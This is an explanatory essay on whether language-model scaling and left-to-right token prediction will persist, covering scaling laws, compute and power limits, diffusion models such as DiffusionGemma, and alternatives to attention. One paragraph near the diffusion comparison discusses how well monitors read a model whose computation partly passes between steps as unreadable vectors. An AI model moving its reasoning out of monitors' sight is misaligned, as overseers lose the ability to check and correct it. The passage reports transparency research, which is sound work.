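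Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to GPT-3, makes the stronger claim that general intelligence needs only simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Its first premise is the observation that large networks trained on broad data acquire abilities nobody designed into them. GPT-3, for instance, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Bowman's history supports this premise, because GPT-3 used roughly 20,000 times as much training compute as the first GPT, with hardly any change in design.

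According to the second premise, this happens because, with enough data, learning a method such as addition becomes simpler than memorising every answer. Branwen expects the same pressure to produce more general forms of reasoning, provided the data are varied enough and somebody pays for the computation.

The claim is that scale is sufficient, so it could be false even if scale remains necessary. The argument is weak where it moves from arithmetic to general intelligence. A skill that seldom affects the next token may take an unrealistic amount of text to learn, and some skills may hardly appear in text at all.

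*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an early sceptical essay, predicted that bigger models would get better at producing text that resembles abstract reasoning, but that little would come of this and they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That prediction has held up poorly. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI work that includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. But the systems behind such work also used reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so their success doesn't show that a larger text predictor would have been enough. The essay also allowed that language models might end up as parts of a general AI, which is close to the persistence claim.

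### Five quantities called scale

A developer can increase the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the compute for pretraining, the compute for reinforcement learning, or the compute used each time the model runs. These five kinds of scaling have had quite different results.

Parameter count is the clearest example of a scaling trend that did not simply continue. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small sub-network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, whose outputs are then combined. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of parameters each token passes through, called the active count, largely determines how much computation it needs.

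| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 530 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | unknown | unknown |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer than a third as many for each token. At two operations per active parameter, it needs about 98 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need 3.2 trillion. These figures leave out some of the computation for attention. We can't tell from Hoffmann's formula whether total or active parameters matter more, because it describes dense models, where the two numbers are the same.

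Even total size is not a good measure of progress. Google's Switch Transformer had about 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The design has changed a great deal since then, and according to later notes in Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the best mixture-of-experts models now use many small experts alongside a core that is always active. In the original 2022 text, Branwen predicted that no dense transformer would exceed the 540 billion parameters of Google's PaLM. The public figures are consistent with this prediction, but the leading closed models could be exceptions.

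Training data has grown more steadily. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion, and the open model Instella-MoE on 7.1 trillion. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. One reason for using more data is that a company whose model will answer millions of questions saves money by training a smaller model for longer, since every later use is cheaper. The supply of good human text limits how far training data can grow.

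Training compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. But the increase has been uneven from one model to the next. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, notes that earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations for pretraining.

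GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI putting its effort into post-training, where it could get better returns. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and considered this a disaster.

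Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run, so it does not prove that scaling has ended. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale post-training productively. It is not publicly known whether GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5.

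Compute for reinforcement learning has probably grown fastest in relative terms, because it started from almost nothing. That would fit post-training's growing share of compute, but the leading companies don't publish comparable figures.

Models also use more compute when they run than they used to, because reasoning models write thousands of extra tokens before they answer. But Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. Developers have used much of this saving to attempt harder problems.

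Company spending combines all of these with other costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. This growth is good evidence that companies still want more computation, but it reveals little about the size of any model. In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

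Of the five, only active parameters have clearly stopped growing in models whose sizes are public. A forecast that scale will persist is therefore safest if "scale" means total computation and riskiest if it means network size.

### Whether the gains continue

Benchmark scores have risen rapidly through 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can compare models that didn't take exactly the same tests. Epoch's data page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, from December 2024, a score of 142.3. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra gives it a score of 167 in September 2026. The leading score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before.

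ARC-AGI is a family of tests meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, a system has to work out how interactive environments operate. People can solve all of these environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. The foundation later reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Leading models had already scored about 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the original test of coloured grid puzzles.

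These results show that progress has continued, but not how much of it came from scale. GPT-5 is the strongest evidence that scale isn't the only source, since it advanced the frontier with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI found large benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though only the first step involved much more pretraining.

Another problem is that ARC scores depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working context. The model was the same, so the software accounted for the difference of 37 percentage points.

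*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that researchers normally derive scaling laws while keeping the architecture and training data the same. This separates the effect of scale from the effects of other changes. Between two commercial releases, however, a developer may change the data, reinforcement learning, length of reasoning, tools and size all at once. To isolate scale, somebody would have to train a small and a large version of a current model with the same recipe and compare them after post-training. Companies surely run such comparisons, but they rarely publish them for their best models.

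Premise 2 is therefore well supported for pretraining loss, its original setting, but less well supported as an explanation of recent progress. The recent evidence better fits a broader version of the premise, that systems improve as developers use more computation and find better ways to use it.

### Cost, power and a possible slowdown

According to Hoffmann's constants, halving the removable part of the loss takes about a hundred times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes a little over three years. Better algorithms shorten that time. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and conclude that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase takes two years. But investment is the larger of the two hardware factors, and it can't keep growing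 2.5-fold a year forever.

Electricity is a more physical constraint. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Suppose a developer used all of that capacity for one training run. A run with a hundred times the computation, completed in the same time, would need ten such sites even if new chips did ten times as much work per watt. That is conceivable, but another hundredfold increase soon afterwards would be much harder.

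The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and computation, said in a 2026 discussion that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One possible reason is that reinforcement learning becomes more expensive to scale up as its share of the training budget grows. If it takes up 1% of the budget, a developer can multiply that spending by 50 while increasing the whole budget by only half. Multiplying it by 50 again would make the new budget about 17 times as large. Part of the recent progress may therefore come from a cheap expansion that developers can make only once.

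Ord's critics doubt that the returns to pretraining have fallen much. They expect larger pretraining runs to be worthwhile again once companies have enough hardware. The disagreement is mostly about how well computation converts into useful skills, which can't be determined from the scaling law for loss.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts from the same sum and multiplies that spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. The leader's advantage in loss grows at first. Then diminishing returns bring both models towards the same floor, and the gap closes even though the leader spends far more.

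With the researchers' preferred constants, the gap is widest a little over three years after the small budget was enough for a leading model. With Kaplan's flatter curve, the gap is widest after about ten years. The evidence from actual models is mixed. The gap in benchmark scores between the best models and those in a fixed low price range has narrowed sharply, but when the researchers compared models by parameter count, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

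A small gap in loss can also matter a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 50-step task without an error in about 61% of attempts, compared with about 8% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer when a task needs several correct answers in a row. They acknowledge that they assume a fixed body of human text to predict. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can keep giving larger systems new things to learn, so the gap need not close.

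Even if the argument is right, it doesn't imply that scale will disappear. The cheap model catches up because its effective compute also grows almost fourfold a year. But developers would lose much of the reward for outspending everyone else, which could weaken the investment that pays for larger systems.

### Some better algorithms need scale too

The convergence argument assumes that a better algorithm helps a small developer as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, gives reason to doubt this. It compares transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before them. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

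At a fairly high loss, 3.4 above the estimated floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss of 2.5, which takes a larger training run to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the compute that leading developers had in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Someone who tested only small models would therefore have seriously underestimated the transformer's advantage.

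Other improvements seemed to give the same gain at every size. These include switching from an older, simpler rule for adjusting the weights to Adam, a popular one, and the smaller refinements that separate a modern transformer from an early one. The study covers only a few changes, and its estimate of the largest gain relies on extrapolation.

Still, the finding makes it harder to separate the contribution of scale from that of better algorithms. Part of the threefold annual gain that Genewein and colleagues attribute to algorithms may exist only because budgets grew enough for the new designs' advantages to appear. If spending on computation levelled off, measured algorithmic progress might slow too. A method that would outperform the current design at full scale may also look unremarkable in the small experiments that most researchers can afford.

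## Predicting one token at a time, from left to right

The models in these scaling studies predict text from left to right, but language modelling doesn't require that order. A model that fills gaps in a sentence, or writes the last word first, also assigns probabilities to text. Developers could therefore drop next-token prediction and keep language modelling. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) says that most leading systems still generate text from left to right, but several alternatives now work well enough for a serious comparison.

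### Parallel training and serial writing

Take the sentence "The glass fell and broke", with one token per word. The chain rule of probability splits its probability into five factors:

$$p(\text{The})\; p(\text{glass}\mid\text{The})\; p(\text{fell}\mid\text{The glass})\; p(\text{and}\mid\text{The glass fell})\; p(\text{broke}\mid\text{The glass fell and})$$

For any text of $T$ tokens,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

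The chain rule is exact, so a good enough next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, including texts that took careful planning. The rule works just as well in any other order, so models go from left to right for practical reasons. Starting from "broke" and working backwards, for example, would give the same total if every factor were right.

Training can run in parallel because the whole sentence is available in advance. The network makes all five predictions in a single pass, while a mask inside attention stops each position from using later words. Each prediction starts from the true preceding words, even where the model would have chosen different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

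A language model writes new text serially, because it needs the fourth word before it can compute probabilities for the fifth. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that when a chip serves a single user, it spends far more of each pass through the network loading weights and stored context from memory than calculating. A busy data centre avoids much of this waste by processing many users' requests together, so each load of the weights serves all of them.

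### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a longtime critic of language models, argues that generating text this way is bound to fail on long answers. Suppose each token has a chance $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others, and one wrong token ruins the answer. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, that probability is 37% for $n = 100$ tokens and 13% for $n = 200$. LeCun prefers systems that predict in an internal vector space, which the section "Learning from experience and video instead of human text" covers.

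The calculation is right, but its assumptions are too strict. Errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. Many tokens, such as the second half of a name, are almost certain, and most of the risk comes from a few decisions. If only 5 of the 100 tokens carry a 1% risk and the rest carry none, the chance of success is about 95%. Many answers also have more than one correct wording.

The assumption that errors are unrecoverable matters even more. If a model notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of getting through 100 tokens without one rises to about 90%. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives an example in which Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right model, was asked to calculate $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$ and give the answer before the reasoning. Committing to an answer too early led Gemma to write −1,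 but it then worked through the steps, reached −25 and corrected itself.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides evidence from longer tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

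These figures are rough. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model still fails half the tasks at its horizon, and human working time doesn't convert neatly into tokens.

Even so, the trend is hard to reconcile with a fixed, substantial error rate. At $e = 0.01$, a model would have a 50% chance of producing just 69 tokens without a fatal error, and work that takes a person several hours usually requires far more tokens than that. Under the formula, making the horizon five times as long requires cutting the rate of fatal errors to about a fifth. METR's results therefore don't refute the exponential, but they suggest that developers can keep lowering $e$. LeCun's argument works only if something must soon stop them, and the formula gives no reason to expect that.

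The argument also applies to any system that builds a long answer in steps it can't revise, even if each step produces more than one token. This includes the diffusion models below, which finish one block of text before starting the next.

### A simple task that next-token training fails

LeCun's argument is about errors a model makes while writing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) identifies a different problem that arises in training.

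The task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several separate paths leading out from a central node. Suppose the paths are 5→12→40→8 and 5→31→77→63. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start, 5, and the goal, 63, and has to write the path 5, 31, 77, 63. Only one connection leads to 63, so an easy method is to trace the path backwards from the goal and then reverse it.

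Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such graphs. These included a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The models reproduced the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five.

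Teacher forcing caused the failure. Once 31 appears in the training text, the model can predict 77 by looking up which connection starts at 31. It can get every later node the same way, without considering the goal. The model quickly learns to predict these easy tokens, and then learns nothing about planning from them. Only the first choice, 12 or 31, requires looking ahead. The model then has to discover the entire backwards procedure from whether it got that one token right. If the procedure has five steps and each could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and nearly all of them do no better than guessing.

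To check this explanation, the researchers forced the models to start down a randomly chosen path. In most settings the models then followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Two changes helped. The first was to have the models write the path backwards from the goal, which let even models trained from scratch solve the task. The second, called teacherless training, replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless filler, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where a model learned the last nodes first and worked back towards the start. In most cases, the models could not fit even the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, also describes teacherless training as inconsistent.

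The experiment shows that the chain rule is a weak defence of next-token prediction, because it guarantees that a next-token predictor for this task exists but not that training will find it. The remedy that worked best still used next-token prediction and changed only the order of the answer. A model that wrote out the path backwards before answering would have the same advantage, so the result supports reasoning before answering more strongly than it supports a new training objective.

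### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction is a smaller change to the objective. After "The glass", a model is usually trained to predict only the next word, "fell". Extra output modules can also predict "and" and "broke" from the same position, and training adds their losses to the usual one. This rewards the network for carrying information about later tokens. Teacherless training is an extreme version in which the model predicts the entire answer at once.

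The extra predictions can also speed up writing, through a method called speculative decoding. A small, fast module drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. It can check them in parallel, as in training, because all the tokens are already there. The system keeps the tokens before the first rejected one and continues from there. With drafts of 8 tokens, the best methods produce about 3 to 6 tokens per pass. On the hardware used in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, multi-token prediction raised Gemma 4's speed from 204 to 303 tokens per second for a single user.

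The main model still determines every token from left to right. When DeepSeek moved its extra prediction module out of the main pretraining run, it kept the faster text generation but dropped the change to the training objective. So far, multi-token prediction has supplemented the usual method rather than replaced it.

### Filling in blanks

Diffusion models change the order in which tokens are predicted. They learn to restore corrupted text, and they write by starting with fully corrupted text and restoring it. In masked diffusion, the most common version, the corrupted tokens are replaced with blanks.

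Each training example starts with a randomly chosen damage level $t$ between 0 and 1, and the training program hides each word with probability $t$. At a level of 0.6, the example sentence might become "The ___ fell ___ ___". The network receives the visible words on both sides of each gap and assigns probabilities to the missing ones. With the usual schedule, training minimises

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}-\log p(x_i\mid\text{visible words})\Big]\,dt.$$

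The factor $1/t$ compensates for lightly masked sentences having fewer gaps to score. The result is an upper bound on the sentence's code length, so masked diffusion is still language modelling, but with a bound in place of the exact chain-rule probability.

To write, the model begins with blanks and fills in the words it is most certain of first:

| Pass | Text after the pass |
|---|---|
| Start | ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ |
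| 1 | The ___ fell and ___ |
| 2 | The glass fell and ___ |
| 3 | The glass fell and broke |

That takes three passes instead of five. Filling both remaining gaps in the second pass would save another pass, but the model picks words within a pass independently. If "The glass fell and broke" and "The ball fell and bounced" are equally likely, two independent choices would produce a mismatch, such as "The ball fell and broke", half the time. Such mismatches become more likely as a diffusion model makes fewer passes. Filling one gap per pass would avoid them but give up the speed advantage.

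DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, uses random words instead of blanks. It starts with something like "seven glass under and Tuesday" and computes probabilities for every position. It then accepts its most certain predictions until their combined uncertainty reaches a set limit, and fills the other positions with new random words. Each pass also receives the previous pass's probabilities as vectors. No word in the block is final until the end, so the model can change words it accepted earlier. On the arithmetic question that Gemma 4 got wrong at first, DiffusionGemma's draft answer changed from −1 to −15 to −25 while the model was writing the reasoning that came after it in the text.

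DiffusionGemma works on blocks of 256 tokens and averages about 12 passes per block. It then finalizes the block and moves on to the next, so it still writes from left to right, one block at a time.

### Adding noise to vectors

In continuous diffusion, the program converts the five words to five vectors and adds random noise to each. The network learns to remove the noise in small steps, and at the end the program replaces each vector with a word, often the one whose vector is nearest. Halfway through, the last vector may lie between the vectors for "broke" and "shattered", so it can represent an approximate meaning before the program chooses a word.

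This approach nearly disappeared after 2023. The essay *Continuous diffusion language models*, by a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on early versions, suggests this was partly because a 2023 study found that a continuous model was 64 times less efficient to train than a left-to-right one. Interest returned in 2026, mainly because developers can train continuous models to turn noise into text in very few steps. In principle, this can keep the words consistent with one another, which avoids the problem of the ball that broke. But generating text in a single step is still hard for a model of limited size, and researchers haven't settled on a standard method.

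### How good and how fast

LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, was the first large-scale attempt to train a masked diffusion model from scratch. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), it performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 15 standard tasks and beat GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a better model of the same size, reports that the original LLaDA remained behind strong left-to-right models such as Qwen2.5. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the LLaDA line up to 100 billion parameters.

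DiffusionGemma allows a more direct comparison because Google made it by retraining Gemma 4, using less than 10% as many tokens as the original training. It can also still write from left to right. The table gives percentage scores for competition mathematics (AIME 2026), advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench), with reasoning switched on in models where it is optional.

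| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, with multi-token prediction | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing left to right | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| DiffusionGemma, using diffusion | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, 100 billion parameters | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

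The speeds were measured on different hardware, so only those of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma are directly comparable. DiffusionGemma is almost five times as fast as Gemma 4 when it writes by diffusion, but it scores 19 points lower in mathematics. Retraining accounts for about 4 of those points, which DiffusionGemma loses even when it writes from left to right. Writing by diffusion accounts for the other 15. In programming, most of the loss comes from retraining.

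This doesn't show that diffusion is inherently worse. Google tuned the final training for speed, which also shortened the model's reasoning, and never pretrained a diffusion model from scratch. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception, beats Gemma 4 in mathematics and programming. But Inception doesn't disclose the model's size, so we can't tell how much of its lead is due to diffusion.

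The speed advantage also depends on how many people use the chip at once. DiffusionGemma takes about three times as long to run one pass over 256 positions as Gemma 4 takes to produce one token, but each pass yields about 20 finished tokens. This is worthwhile when the chip would otherwise sit idle waiting for its memory. With about 32 simultaneous users, Gemma 4 catches up in total output because its chip is already busy. In Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) recommend Gemma 4 where quality matters most and warn that diffusion can cost more in heavily used cloud services, which are the kind the largest AI companies run.

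Inception has continued to scale up. In September 2026, its *Introducing Mercury 2.5* described the model as the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge. A month later, Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduced Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. Inception reports that Mercury 3 generates 1,068 tokens per second and matches or exceeds the quality of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Constantin (2026) notes in *Inception's Mercury 3* that these benchmark results are self-reported. Both rival models were optimised for speed, so even if the results hold up, they don't show that diffusion matches the most capable systems.

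Monitors that read DiffusionGemma's output did about as well as they did with Gemma 4, even though part of DiffusionGemma's computation passes between steps as vectors that people can't read. Engels and colleagues found that they could restrict those vectors to the eight most likely tokens at each position without lowering the model's scores. They caution that future diffusion models trained differently could be less transparent.

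### When the same text comes round again

The best argument for replacing next-token prediction with diffusion is that diffusion may learn more from a limited amount of text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with a billion parameters each, one by next-token prediction and the other by masked diffusion. Every model processed 96 billion tokens in total, but the amount of distinct text varied from 0.5 billion tokens, repeated 192 times, to 96 billion with no repetition.

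Next-token prediction did better when there was plenty of fresh text. When there was little distinct text, it did better at first but then stopped improving, and diffusion overtook it. This happened sooner with larger models and later with more or better text. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens did about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. In a bigger test, two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of each kind, trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code about 150 times, and the diffusion model again did better.

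A likely reason is that a diffusion model has different hidden words to predict each time the text is repeated. In the five-word sentence, a next-token model has the same five predictions to make every time, while a diffusion model has 32 possible choices of which words are hidden. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which compared 100 models of each kind, also attributes the advantage to practice at predicting tokens in many different orders.

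If that is the reason, developers may be able to get the benefit without diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) tested a hybrid that kept the ordinary next-token loss but hid random words in the input. On repeated data, the hybrid did almost exactly as well as full diffusion, while standard next-token training began to overfit. Ni and colleagues had also tried adding noise to next-token training, which helped but did not close the gap with diffusion. The two results conflict, and the choice of noise may explain why. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the broader point that nobody has shown diffusion to be the best way of hiding information from a model, even when data are scarce.

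These experiments are also much smaller than the training of a leading system. In Ni's main comparison, diffusion overtook left-to-right prediction within the training run only when there were no more than about 1.5 billion distinct tokens, while developers pretrain on trillions. Diffusion needs more computation as well. It looks most useful where there is little text, as with clinical records or languages with few speakers. Leading developers would have a reason to adopt it for pretraining if they ran short of fresh text but had computation to spare.

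### What a switch would look like

For now, the evidence favours left-to-right prediction staying central, though in a changed form. It gives better quality than diffusion from comparable weights and suits busy servers, and Google used it to produce the starting point for its own diffusion model. Diffusion is likely to be used more alongside it, in fast models and as the drafting module in speculative decoding. This forecast is less certain than the one for language modelling as a whole, because language modelling would continue even after a complete switch to diffusion.

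There would be convincing evidence of a switch if a leading developer pretrained its most capable general model from scratch to fill gaps or remove noise, and the model also wrote its answers that way. A fast secondary model or one converted from left-to-right weights wouldn't be enough. High output speed wouldn't be enough either, because speculative decoding also makes left-to-right models faster. An earlier sign would be diffusion matching next-token prediction in a large-scale comparison with equal computation and plenty of fresh text.

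## The transformer and the tokenizer

DiffusionGemma changes the order in which a model predicts tokens, but it still uses Gemma 4's transformer. Developers can also replace the transformer or the tokenizer while keeping text prediction. The transformer's attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, and the tokenizer gives the model no direct information about how words are spelled. Developers have modified attention in many of the largest open models, but they have mostly left the tokenizer alone.

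### What attention computes

At each position, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector that arrives there. The layer compares the position's query with the keys of earlier positions, and the closer the match, the more of that position's value it takes in. In "The glass fell off the table and broke", the query at "and" might match the keys at "glass" and "fell", so that the values from those two words dominate the result. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

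$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds one score for every pair of positions. The softmax function turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A mask removes the scores for later positions.

A text of $T$ tokens therefore has $T(T+1)/2$ scores, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens. A text a thousand times as long has about a million times as many scores, or 500 billion. Every attention layer has to compute its own set.

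Attention adds little computation on short texts. GPT-3 had 96 layers and represented each token as a vector of 12,288 numbers. In a dense model of that shape, attending to 1,000 earlier tokens adds about 1% to the computation for the next token. Attending to a million earlier tokens would take about 13 times as much computation as the rest of the network.

In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach cites a proof that this quadratic growth in computation is unavoidable unless a well-known conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the proof covers only the computation of attention. A layer that computes something else and needs less computation might model text just as well, and only experiments can settle that.

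### The memory that attention needs

While writing, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store is the key-value cache. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each of these has 128 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes. The cache therefore grows by

$$80\times 8\times 2\times 128\times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}.$$

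For a million tokens, that comes to 328 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the model's weights. Dubach gives a similar figure, 320 gigabytes, for a model of this size.

When a chip serves many users together, it can load the weights once for all of them at each step. But each user has a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of it for every new token.

### Replacing the record with a summary

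State-space models, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known, keep a state of fixed size instead of a growing cache. At each token $x_t$ the network fades the old state and adds something new:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t .$$

In Mamba, $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current token, so the network can learn to keep a name in its state and let a filler word fade. The state takes up as much memory after ten million tokens as after ten, but the model can't recover a detail that the state has lost.

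Removing the softmax from standard attention gives a similar design, called linear attention. The layer can then add up the products of values and keys in a single matrix, $W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$, and compute its output for a query $q$ as $W_t q$.

For example, suppose a text says that Ann has locker 10, Bob has locker 20 and Cem has locker 30. Each key has two numbers, with Ann at (1, 0), Bob at (0, 1) and Cem at (0.6, 0.8). Each value is a single number, so the state is a pair of numbers. After Ann and Bob, the state is (10, 20), and the model gives both lockers correctly. But a plane has only two perpendicular directions, so Cem's key has to overlap with the others. Adding 30 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the state to (28, 44), and the model now gives Ann's locker as 28 instead of 10.

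Newer versions use the delta rule, which first looks up what the state already returns for a key and then writes only the difference between that and the new value. For Cem, the state returns 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 22, so the layer writes the missing 8. Cem's answer is then exact, and the errors in the other answers are smaller.

Ordinary attention keeps the three entries separate. If the network has learned to multiply its scores by 50, a query for Ann scores 50 against her key, 0 against Bob's and 30 against Cem's. The softmax then gives Ann's entry practically all the weight.

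| Method | Ann (10) | Bob (20) | Cem (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 28 | 44 | 52 |
| Linear attention with the delta rule | 14.8 | 26.4 | 30 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |

Keys in real models often have 128 numbers, so one such matrix can hold 128 facts without interference. A model has many of these matrices and can learn which facts to store, but a long enough list of facts will still overload them.

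Forgetting on purpose makes room for new facts. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update for Kimi Delta Attention, a layer from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}D_t + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - W_{t-1}D_t k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The diagonal matrix $D_t$ sets how fast each part of the memory fades, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes the correction. If every part fades at the same rate, the formula reduces to that of an earlier layer, Gated DeltaNet. Separate rates seem to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi's layer lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

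In 2024, Nvidia researchers tested how removing attention affects performance, using models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. A Mamba-2 model without attention matched the transformer on many tasks but was worse at copying from its context, for example when looking up a number in a phone book. A hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Apparently, a few attention layers were enough to handle most of the exact recall.

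### Reading only part of the record

Sparse attention stores an entry for every token but reads only some of the entries. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small module called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token a rough relevance score. Attention then runs over the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one entry in 62. A token that the indexer does not select contributes nothing at that step, but it stays in the cache and a later query can still select it. The model could recall Ann's locker number from a very long list, provided the indexer ranks her entry high enough.

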